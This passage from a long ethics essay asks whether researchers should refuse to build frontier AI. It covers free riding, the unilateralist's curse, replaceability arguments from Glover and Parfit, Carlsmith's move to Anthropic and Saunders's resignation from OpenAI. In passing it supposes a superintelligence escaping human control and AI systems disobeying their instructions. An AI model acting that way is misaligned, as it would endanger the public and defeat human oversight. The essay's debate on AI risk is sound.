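Everyone would be better off if nobody built. But whatever the others do, a researcher who builds gains 5 and loses only 0.01 of his own security, so he is 4.99 better off, while his colleagues lose 9.99 between them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes much the same point about AI companies. He compares a company that follows its short-term incentives and tells itself that someone else would do it anyway to a player who never cooperates in a game where everyone would gain by cooperating.

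The temptation is exactly as strong as it was when the work protected people, but the refuser's position is reversed. In that case, a lone refuser finished 5 points ahead of her 999 colleagues. Now she finishes 5 points behind them, at −9.99 to their −4.99, although she is the only one who has not added to the danger. She suffers the harm the others cause without the pay that partly makes up for it.

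The example leaves out everyone who is not a researcher, about eight billion people in reality. If it included just 1,000 bystanders who shared the danger, each builder would take 19.99 points from other people to gain 5, and the bystanders would get nothing in return.

The term "free rider" does not always fit the builders. It fits a lone builder among 999 refusers, who is comfortable only because everyone else has held back. When 999 people build and one refuses, each builder gains only 0.01 from her restraint, so they have almost nothing to free-ride on. The builders can also adapt the refusers' defence that nobody has told researchers they must do capabilities work, since nobody has forbidden it either. The fisherman who kept polluting the lake treated his neighbours unfairly because they had all agreed to stop, but AI researchers have no such agreement.

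But people can do wrong without breaking an agreement. If a man's waste gets into the drinking water, a neighbouring family that laid no pipe of its own has every right to complain, whether or not the village has a rule about it. Critics therefore have a better case against the builders for endangering people than for cheating them. How serious that charge is depends partly on how the danger grows.

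### How the danger grows

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what individuals contributed. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it depends on the largest, as when many people attempt something very important to the community and only one has to succeed. He showed that people undersupply a good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added up, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

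The table assumes addition. Each builder makes the world slightly more dangerous, so each refusal makes it slightly safer, however many other people build.

The danger might instead begin at a threshold. Suppose nothing bad happens while fewer than 300 researchers build, but once 300 do, all 1,000 lose 10 points each. If 299 build, they harm nobody, like the holidaymaker with the powerful fishing hook. But they are safe only because the other 701 have held back, and if those others would have liked to build too, the 299 are clearly free riders.

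Nobody would know in advance how many people were going to build, so each builder would risk being the one who brought the number to 300. The whole group would then lose 10,000 points. If the chance of this is greater than 1 in 2,000, the expected loss to the group exceeds the builder's gain of 5. But he would lose only 10 points himself, so he has a selfish reason to stop only if the chance is greater than 1 in 2. If the chance is between those figures, he can expect to gain by building even though the group can expect to lose.

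Alternatively, a single builder could bring the whole loss of 10 on everyone. Restraint would then follow the weakest-link rule. If nobody else is building, a researcher who starts will gain 5 and lose 10, so even a selfish one would hold back. Hirshleifer thought something similar explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

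This restraint is fragile, though, because once one person builds, everyone loses 10, and each of the others can cut that loss to 5 by building too. Nobody can free ride on restraint in these conditions, because the first person to build ends it. Building first is closer to endangering the whole group than to taking a benefit that others keep providing.

Frontier AI may involve more than one of these patterns. Accidents and misuse probably become more common as capable systems spread, while a superintelligence might need to escape human control only once. But the "single builder" of a superintelligence would be a company or a government. A pretraining researcher would contribute only a small part of that effort, even if the effort as a whole could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

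### One optimist is enough

Weakest-link restraint can also fail when everyone means well. People hold back for fear of disaster only if they expect one, and when many people have to guess the risk, someone will probably underestimate it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out how often this would happen. They imagined *N* people, any of whom could launch a project alone, and who all cared only about the common good. The project has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each launches the project if her estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. If the project is harmful, so that *V* is negative, the probability that somebody launches it is

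P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One person alone would launch the project about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the probability that at least one launches it is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. This happens even though none of them is greedy and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone and a larger group is likely to include someone more optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

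The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have made the same decision. When war broke out he changed his mind, because Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

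The founding of several AI companies was similar in that a small group needed only to convince itself that its own lab would do good. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals and distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic, and later of Elon Musk's xAI, distrusted OpenAI. The model does not fit perfectly, because it assumes pure altruism and these founders also stood to become very rich.

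#### Deferring to other people

To lift the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to set a higher threshold for acting. In a version of their model where good and bad projects are equally common, two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. Another way is to hold a vote, or imagine one, and respect the result. A person who does this can still think the majority is wrong, as long as she does not act on that belief.

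The principle also applies to people who could block a good project alone, such as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, who can each veto a resolution. Coxon had no veto, and Anthropic could carry on training models without him, so he had less reason to defer to his colleagues, most of whom stayed. If he was too pessimistic, the company lost one researcher. Optimists who launch a harmful project can do much more damage, so the unilateralist's curse is a better argument against building than against resigning.

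A vote among people who are able to build frontier AI would in any case be a poor test. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot launch a project because they decided long ago that it would be harmful and so never acquired the means. Leaving them out skews the result. A poll of Anthropic's pretraining team would not include Coxon, or any graduate who had read about the labs and gone into medicine. Bostrom and colleagues add that there may be moral grounds for giving a vote to everyone the project would affect.

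The main objection to conformity is that mavericks have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that scholars in past ages were perhaps too obedient and so benefited from some extra boldness. Ellsberg's example also gives the builders little support. He told the public something officials had hidden, which is closer to what Coxon did when he resigned than to what he did when he trained models.

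*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational, altruistic people would not behave as naively as people in the model do, though they would still do far better to take a majority vote. A rational person would realise that her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and that their restraint is evidence against the project. This correction is sensible, but it makes little difference to a researcher with a job offer from a frontier lab, because several labs are already building and so have not held back. It would matter more if every lab had declined to let its models design their own successors and one lab was thinking of going first.

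### Taking risks with other people's lives

Häggström makes a more direct argument that does not depend on free riding. He imagines a family in a taxi when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has to decide whether to release a powerful new model. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill everyone on earth, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Unlike the driver, Altman would also be taking the risk without first asking the people exposed to it.

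Coxon made a similar complaint in the thread announcing his resignation, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He called joining the final stage of the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Some of the people taking this gamble openly put the risk well above the taxi driver's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*.

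Often one group creates a danger and another faces it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the experts held mainly AI developers, governments and regulators responsible for dealing with AI's risks, but generally considered other groups most vulnerable to them. The same is true of flying and medicines. But airlines and drug companies face strong outside pressure to protect the public, while for AI the equivalent mechanisms are new or missing.

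#### Whose consent would be enough

Häggström admits that informed consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient, does not transfer well to large projects. Giving every affected person a veto would stop technological progress, but without a veto some people would face the danger without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that nothing of the kind existed. Even this consent would be incomplete, since American voters would not be consenting for Kenyans, who would face the same danger.

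Voters would also have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate for AI's benefits. His own is 2 per cent, partly because AI might save us from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

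People may sometimes impose a risk without consent to prevent a greater one. For example, a passer-by who finds a man unconscious beside a burning car may drag him across a busy road. Defenders of careful labs see the labs' work similarly, and if they are right about the labs' rivals, they have a good reply to Häggström. But unlike the passer-by, who has no time to ask and did not start the fire, the labs have had years to ask for consent and are contributing to the AI race.

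People who refuse to build AI do not need the public's consent in the way builders do. A chemist who declines to develop a new medicine does not put anybody in danger by declining, and she does not need permission from everyone who might have taken it. The same is true of refusing to build AI, even though sick people may wait a long time for a cure that AI might have found sooner, and never agreed to that wait.

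#### One researcher's share

Häggström's argument is aimed at company leaders, but it also applies to ordinary researchers, even if their individual shares of the risk seem too small to count. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If one researcher's work raised the probability of extinction by only one in a billion, the same calculation would give eight deaths, which is still a serious harm to be responsible for.

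Häggström himself does not entirely trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A researcher who believed that her work lowered the probability by one in a billion could also use this one to claim that she was saving eight lives. Still, the calculation is a good reply to the claim that a small share of a huge risk must be negligible.

### A duty or a sacrifice

People usually praise someone who supplies a public good at her own expense, but seldom think she had to. If a villager spent her savings on the levee, her neighbours would thank her. If frontier AI is a hazard, though, a refuser contributes by not endangering people. We expect that of everyone and don't consider it generous, just as we expect a driver to slow down in a village even if it makes him late.

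A duty to refuse could rest on fairness or on harm. If it rests on fairness, a researcher owes restraint to people who are restraining themselves for her benefit. This would be a strong reason to refuse if 999 others had already done so, but very few have. If the duty rests on harm, she owes it to everyone she would endanger, even if other people are endangering them too. The weak point of the harm argument is its claim that her work makes a difference, since someone else might do it if she declined.

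The harm argument does not bind all researchers alike, because they disagree too much about the danger. Like Kant's test, it binds a researcher who shares Coxon's estimate of the danger and has no reason to think her own work lowers it, but not a colleague who has carefully concluded that her lab makes people safer. If that colleague is mistaken, she is still endangering people, though in good faith.

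Even for Coxon, a duty not to build would cover only part of what he did. If pretraining was as dangerous as he believed, it would have been wrong for him to stay two more months to collect his shares. But the duty would not have required him to explain himself to millions of people or promise to give away the value of his OpenAI stake. Those acts went beyond what he owed, unless he also owed something for the years he had already spent on the work.

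### Whether to blame the builders

Barrett's table lists both norms and treaties as ways to maintain mutual restraint. Grace gives the example of the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, although doing so would sometimes have brought a military advantage. She thinks this is partly because a state that used one would ruin its reputation. AI researchers have no treaty, but they could develop a similar taboo. In 2025, members of an online forum about AI risk argued over whether to create one by condemning people who work at AI companies.

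The harshest participant wanted critics to call these people evil, and to shun them until they left and told the public what they had seen. He argued that nobody would believe a parent who said strangers were threatening his children but would not denounce the strangers. He added that human groups have always used shame to make their members cooperate, and that a decade of polite conversation with AI developers had not slowed them down. He also compared the industry with tobacco, saying that tobacco kills about eight million people a year and superintelligence could kill eight billion. In his view, AI workers could not plead ignorance, because most had heard the arguments and their own chief executives had acknowledged the risk.

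A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that most people in the labs were either ordinary employees who vaguely believed they were doing good or principled people trying hard to improve the world. He thought working at a lab required less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if its effects could be much worse, because lab workers do not believe they are causing such harm. He preferred to blame people for particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly public statement. He believed his own work reduced the risk overall, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it was a terrible and immensely harmful mistake.

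Others took positions in between. One would call the work evil but usually not the worker, because the label makes it harder for a person to change his mind gradually. Another said that good intentions do not remove responsibility, since someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud ought to help the customers it cheated. The Anthropic researcher accepted that negligence and wilful ignorance could be serious failings. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said he found comparisons with Nazi officials abhorrent and that such talk gave him no wish to engage with the people who held these views.

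Much of this dispute confuses whether an act is wrong with whether the person who does it is bad. If frontier AI is a grave hazard, building it may be wrong even when the builder is kind and sincere. How much to blame him depends on what he believed, how carefully he formed the belief, and what he stood to gain from it. By this standard, a researcher who agrees with Coxon about the danger but stays for the money deserves a lot of blame, while one who has honestly reached the opposite conclusion deserves little.

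The comparison with tobacco is too simple, because cigarette makers sell a product already known to kill, while AI researchers disagree in good faith about systems that do not exist yet. But the Anthropic researcher should be more troubled by his own figure than by the word "evil". He accepts a one-in-four chance that he is doing immense harm to people who have never agreed to it, and they are entitled to ask why he is confident enough to continue.

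Shaming people might also have the wrong effect, since it would presumably weigh most on those who already have doubts. The nuclear taboo applies mainly to the governments that decide whether to use the weapons, rather than to the technicians who maintain them. A taboo on reckless AI development could similarly begin with the executives who set the pace, since they have more power to change it than any researcher they employ.

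## The view that refusing is futile and the concerned should work inside the companies

A researcher may agree that frontier AI endangers everyone and still see no point in refusing to build it. She may think her refusal would change nothing, because the lab would soon replace her and produce the same models. Or she may think it would do harm, because her replacement would care less about safety.

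The claim that refusing is futile fits awkwardly with the claim that concerned researchers should work inside the companies, though people often make both. If a lab would do exactly the same work without a particular researcher, her refusal is harmless, but she would also achieve nothing by joining. If her replacement would do the job differently, joining makes a difference, and she has to ask whether it is a good one. To hold both claims, she has to believe that the lab could easily find her technical skill elsewhere but not her caution. That may well be true in some jobs. It depends on her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she declined it.

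### The scientist who takes the job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover 2003, in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. His position is much like that of Williams's George, except that he accepts the post.

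The excuse that someone else would do the job anyway would also cover hired killers and torturers for a brutal police force, since somebody can always be found to do that work. Few of us take the excuse seriously in such cases. Yet Glover thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to answer, because the victims suffer either way.

He distinguished it from a weaker excuse, that one person's act makes only a small difference. This excuse sometimes rests on what *Making No Difference* (2019), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, calls a size illusion. A donor who saves one person from starving hardly reduces world hunger, but saving a life is still a large benefit.

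In other cases each person's effect is tiny. If everyone has to save electricity during a shortage and one man leaves his heater on, the whole community may lose power for an extra hundredth of a second, which nobody could notice. Glover argued that the man should still count his fraction of the harm rather than treating it as zero, and called this the principle of divisibility. He defended it with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later they want to raid it again but now worry about doing harm. Every plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But each bandit has again eaten a hundred beans, and the villagers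 are as hungry as they were the week before.

A capabilities researcher may similarly speed up a model by an amount too small to measure. Under the principle of divisibility, she cannot count that contribution as nothing, but the principle does not settle whether it is enough to matter. In a student discussion recorded by Pomona College, one student objected that everyone in Los Angeles adds to its air pollution but nobody adds much, so one person's contribution may be too small to be wrong. Another replied that the aim was only to show that we do harm more often than we think. The objection is fair for traffic fumes but weaker when the possible harm is everyone's death.

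But the bandits were not replaceable. If one of them had stayed at home, a bean would have stayed on every plate. If another bandit had been waiting to take his place, the villagers would have lost everything anyway, and the first bandit's share of the harm would not have measured the difference he made.

### Two rescues and a murder

Derek Parfit's 1984 chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" bears closely on replacement. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he concluded that one of the mistakes was his own.

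The argument begins with Parfit's example of a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can raise them in a lift by standing on a platform, and five people are available. One of the five could instead save ten other people without help. If all five go to the platform, those ten die needlessly, because the other four would have saved all the miners anyway. This is true even though each of the five can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives, which sounds better than ten. Parfit concluded that a person should compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she does not, and ignore her share of the credit.

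This way of counting favours the weapons scientist, because he makes nobody worse off by taking a job if an equally able rival would have taken it. But it also greatly reduces the credit due to people who join a lab to do good. If a safety researcher designs a test that a colleague would have designed a month later, she has only made it available a month sooner, however important it is. She also has to subtract the good she could have done elsewhere, just as the fifth rescuer should subtract the ten people he could have saved.

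Parfit saw that whether an act is wrong does not depend only on the difference it makes. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference, given what the other does, yet both are plainly murderers. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The set must include only the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, since otherwise we could add any bystander to the group.

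That condition gives an odd result when other people are waiting to take the job. If a lab could replace its entire pretraining team, the team could not have prevented the harm by leaving, and the smallest group that could have prevented it includes applicants who were never hired. It would be strange if a researcher became less responsible for her work because other people had applied to do it.

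Parfit later decided that we never need to appeal to what people do together. His draft distinguishes between the act that would be right if we knew all the facts and the act that is right given what we have reason to believe. In a new version of the flood, ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We should close the third gate, even though we know that closing one of the other two would save all ten. He also remarked that in the shooting it would be hard to be sure that either bullet alone would have killed.

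Kagan (2011) describes a class of cases in which the results are bad if enough people act, although it seems to make no difference what any given person does. A researcher considering a job at a lab can rarely know that hers is one of these cases. If she refuses, the lab may find someone just as good next week, or it may take six months and settle for someone slower. If the chance of the slower, worse hire is one in ten, the expected effect of her joining is about a tenth of what it would be if that outcome were certain. Parfit warned in his chapter against rounding such chances down to zero when the stakes are high. If each component of a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day, an engineer who ignored chances that small would soon cause a catastrophe, because there are many components and many days.

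### What else a refusal changes

Even if the weapons laboratory will certainly hire someone equally good, the scientist's decision may have other effects, and Glover thought these were the best reply to the scientist's excuse. He did not think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone took the job. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that this question must include every circumstance that affects the results, so that it becomes something like "What if every qualified biologist accepted such a job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it?" This version has the same answer as the question about one biologist.

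As a side effect, a scientist who refuses a weapons job is free to look for more useful work. The rival who takes the job probably did not choose his career for its social usefulness, so society may gain from having him in weapons research instead of the refuser. The refusal may also make colleagues think a little less well of weapons research. And the refuser can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, as he would if he did the research himself, however subtle his reasons.

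The job may also change the person who takes it. Glover imagined a scientist who accepts the post intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired, so that the laboratory achieves less. The scientist would have to deceive his employers every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. He might also come to despise himself. A researcher who joined a frontier lab to slow it down would run both risks, and she would do better to take a job she can perform honestly.

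Side effects do not always favour refusal. If the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and has few other job prospects, nobody may notice his refusal and his children will suffer for it. Coxon was in almost the opposite position, with few money worries and a huge audience, so most of the effects of his resignation did not depend on whether Anthropic could replace him.

Glover was harder on people who refuse whatever the side effects. He named their principle after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people may suffer for the sake of this man's moral purity. He recalled a story in Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out by an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar, when other sinners catch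 hold of it. She kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also thought we confuse admiring a person with approving of what she does. One can admire Coxon's honesty and still believe he would have done more good by staying.

### When the replacement cares less

The claim that a careful person should take the job so that a careless one does not is more persuasive for some jobs than for others. Someone who tests models for hazardous abilities can miss a danger through indifference, and a careful tester will catch more. Caution makes less difference in pretraining. A better pretraining researcher mainly produces a better model, so if she is more talented than the person who would replace her, she may speed up the development she fears.

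Most of the good a careful person could do inside a lab is therefore safety work, which a refuser in the sense used here has not refused. A pretraining researcher who wants to protect the public from inside the lab has a reason to change teams. She has a reason to stay in pretraining only if her caution affects how the team works, for example because she can delay a training run or senior people listen to her.

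The effect of her refusal also depends on where her replacement comes from. If he leaves a rival lab, the rival has to replace him in turn. If he leaves a hospital or a bank, the lab she left is back to full strength, and the frontier labs have one more researcher than if he had stayed there. The vacancies may run through several companies, and nobody can trace them in advance. Companies seldom offer enormous salaries to people they can easily replace with equals, so leading capabilities researchers, who receive such salaries, are probably less replaceable than the common excuse implies. Their refusals then matter more, and so does the help they give by staying.

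### A philosopher goes to Anthropic

The fullest defence of working inside a frontier company comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was about to join the company in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave, not to make the company's models more capable.

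Carlsmith thinks that a frontier company can do some good things that others cannot do as well, or at all. It can study alignment on the most advanced models and publish what it learns. It can show the world when a model behaves alarmingly, and its warnings may carry unusual weight because it is a leader in the industry. It can also set an example for other companies, argue for regulation and pauses, and at the right moment use its AI systems for alignment research on a huge scale. He judges that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighs what it adds to the race. The field seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic.

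He recognises a weakness in that thought experiment. If Anthropic did not exist, its staff would be doing something else, and some might be working for governments or independent safety groups. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would badly hurt the company. This is a large concession, because pausing at the right time would be the most valuable item on his list and also the one that would hurt the company most.

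Anthropic's stated bet is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the company should be at the frontier. This applies the claim about replacement to a whole company, and it has the same weakness as the weapons scientist's excuse, because whether powerful AI is coming regardless, and how soon, depends partly on what companies like Anthropic do.

#### Why the employer's record does not settle it

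Carlsmith is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is good for the world, but his decision does not depend on it. If the company did more harm than good, he would expect the same of most of its employees, because employees generally strengthen whatever their employer is doing. But a particular employee can push in another direction. For example, a hygiene inspector may improve a bad abattoir even though the world would be better off if it closed. Carlsmith believes some of his acquaintances are doing good at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he has a similar view of safety researchers at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger.

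He accepts that taking a job can be wrong even if it has good results, perhaps because people like him should follow a common policy, but he has a fairly strong intuition that at least some of these people are acting rightly. The intuition is reasonable, but it does little to justify most employees of a harmful company, because someone whose job is to advance the company's main product strengthens what it does in the most direct way.

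He responds to the suggestion that worried people should work only on restraining AI development, and only from outside the companies. He argues that the world also needs to learn how to make AI safe, because most pauses are meant to give time for that. He adds that people inside a company can promote restraint too, for instance by getting it to share evidence of danger.

#### What he concedes

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. He believes that Anthropic itself could cause the extinction or disempowerment of humanity, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. In his view, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker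 AI systems solve the problem quickly while people struggle to check their work.

He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present danger. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else will build it anyway. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any of these companies try.

He also has doubts about his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Working at Anthropic could distort his opinions and his willingness to state them, and affect his finances. Under his agreement with the company, it approves what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects. He intends to live so that he would be comfortable quitting. He also worries that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic,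 and admits that he is adding to the problem.

One reader commented that the objections Carlsmith listed amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored the option of opposing the company, perhaps as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the same considerations differently. The second reader is right that a person can list objections honestly without being bound to act on them. But the first found a gap, because the value of a job depends on the alternatives, and Carlsmith chose not to explain how he compared his.

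### The gain in numbers

Some invented figures show how close such a decision can be. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a careful company leads the field, 30 per cent if another company does, and 1 per cent if governments and companies agree to a coordinated halt. If a halt is very unlikely at present and the two kinds of company are equally likely to lead, the overall risk is about 22.5 per cent.

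A researcher who joins the careful company raises its chance of leading by one in ten thousand, after allowing for the person who would otherwise have had her job. Since the risk of catastrophe is 15 percentage points lower when the careful company leads, she cuts the overall risk by 0.0015 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, this small reduction saves 120,000 lives on average.

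Her decision may have other effects, though, and quite small ones can cancel the gain or exceed it.

| What joining changes | Effect on the overall risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The careful company's chance of leading rises by 0.0001 | −0.0015 |
| The chance of a halt falls by 0.00007 | +0.0015 |
| The careful company's own risk rises from 15% to 15.003% | +0.0015 |
| The careful company's own risk falls from 15% to 14.99% | −0.005 |

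A halt would lower the risk from about 22.5 per cent to 1 per cent, so losing even a slim chance of one matters a lot. A researcher might reduce that chance by improving the company's reputation or by being unavailable to advise a government. But if the chance of a halt is only 1 per cent, a fall of 0.00007 is about one part in 140 of it, and very few people have that much influence on world politics. Someone with Coxon's audience might, but an ordinary engineer probably does not, so this worry should not be decisive for her.

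She should worry more about the third row. If her work makes the careful company one part in five thousand more likely to lead, it may also make the company one part in five thousand more dangerous, by bringing forward its next model before anyone understands the last one, in which case the two effects cancel out. In the last row, someone whose safety work lowers the company's own risk from 15 per cent to 14.99 per cent does more than three times as much good as someone who helps it win, even though the company has only an even chance of leading.

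These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure effects of this size. If the other company were only slightly more dangerous than the careful one, at 20 per cent instead of 30, the gain from helping the careful company to lead would fall by two-thirds. So a capabilities researcher who says she is reducing the risk has to be confident that her employer is much safer than its rivals, and that she is not narrowing that difference by helping the company move faster.

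### Why some engineers hear no

Several software engineers asked a writer on an online forum whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always told them no. He thought the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work either helps them continue or gives them an excuse to. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made the models behave better, but also made them much easier to sell. He praised some of the alignment research from Anthropic and Google DeepMind but considered it too little, too late.

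He also doubted that insiders can raise the alarm. A new employee is unlikely to see the most sensitive information, because labs reserve it for senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and may wait so long for undeniable evidence that the warning comes too late. Many of the people who tried to steer OpenAI from within have left. He replied to engineers who said "better me than someone else" that they were assuming their work would not noticeably speed up capabilities, that it would noticeably improve safety, and that they could do nothing better outside, such as advising on policy. He added that anyone a frontier lab would hire could do useful research elsewhere.

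His last point is his best, and many engineers who feel they must choose between a lab and idleness should take it seriously. But he counts effects unevenly. He says one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, yet he also says joining a lab is among the worst mistakes a person can make. If one researcher can hardly improve the outcome, one can hardly worsen it either, unless there is reason to think harm is easier to do. Pretraining may offer such a reason, because the employer wants the work to succeed and will give it every resource. A reason is harder to find for someone who tests models for hazardous abilities.

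### Judging a race from inside it

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams, gives a different reason for distrusting the insider's calculation in *Principles for the AGI Race*, which is that insiders are badly placed to make it. He argues that simply choosing the act with the best expected results ignores the ways a person's picture of the world may be wrong and their thinking corrupt. He says people who have spent years building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong.

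He says someone is racing when she does something that would otherwise be bad for others, on the grounds that it helps her win and that her winning would be better for the world than a rival's. A capabilities researcher at a careful lab who defends her work this way is racing by his definition, even if nobody else speeds up in response. He does not forbid racing outright, but he asks people who race to write down in advance when they would stop, to check that their rivals really are close, and to seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation.

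For acts that put others at significant risk, Saunders wants the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, and an independent review of the case. To pass this test, the researcher in the illustration would have to be sure that joining lowered the chance of a halt by no more than 0.000007. Nobody could be sure of that, and perhaps nobody could be sure of passing such a test in any job that touches AI, including campaigning against it. His margin makes more sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, because there is something to measure and someone to review it.

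Saunders's own experience offers some evidence about influence from inside. While OpenAI was drafting rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a model rated "Critical", the highest risk level in the draft. Saunders and several colleagues argued that the company should promise not to release models at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. But the chief executive kept the final decision, and Saunders felt ignored when he proposed other ideas to people in power. Many or all of those who had spoken up in that discussion later left the company.

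So insiders did change a policy, which outsiders were not in a position to do. But their influence did not last, and a promise that depends on the people who demanded it is weaker once they leave. Saunders thinks that when employees are denied information, see bad decisions go uncorrected and can no longer trust their leaders, the safest default is to leave.

### Los Alamos and after

Saunders sometimes imagined himself as a physicist in the 1940s, joining the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and later watching the news from Hiroshima. He hopes he would have resigned like Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944 once the German threat had faded. Rotblat's refusal did not stop the project, and America used the bomb the following year. That does not mean he should have stayed, because his reason for joining had gone.

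The physicists who stayed on the project and objected did not prevent the bomb's use either. Their position gave them knowledge and standing, but no say in the decision. Leo Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic weapons until Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

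Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but later returned to help with it. The United States built the weapon anyway, so his career is poor evidence for either refusing or working from inside. These examples suggest that one scientist, however distinguished, can seldom stop a large, well-funded project that a government wants, whether he resigns or stays and argues. Frontier labs are private companies that depend on a small number of specialists, so a researcher may have more power over them than Rotblat had over an army.

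That power may not last, because AI systems could replace researchers who leave. As these systems take over more of the work of building their successors, a lab will lose less when someone resigns. It will also gain less from any one careful person who stays to do that work. Employees who still decide what the systems may do, or who check the results, will keep their influence longer than those whose work the systems can do.

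## Is frontier AI a shared defence or a shared danger?

Some people call Coxon a free rider, while others say this of his former colleagues. The two groups can agree about fairness, but they disagree about whether the labs' work protects or endangers the public.

### A test for protective goods

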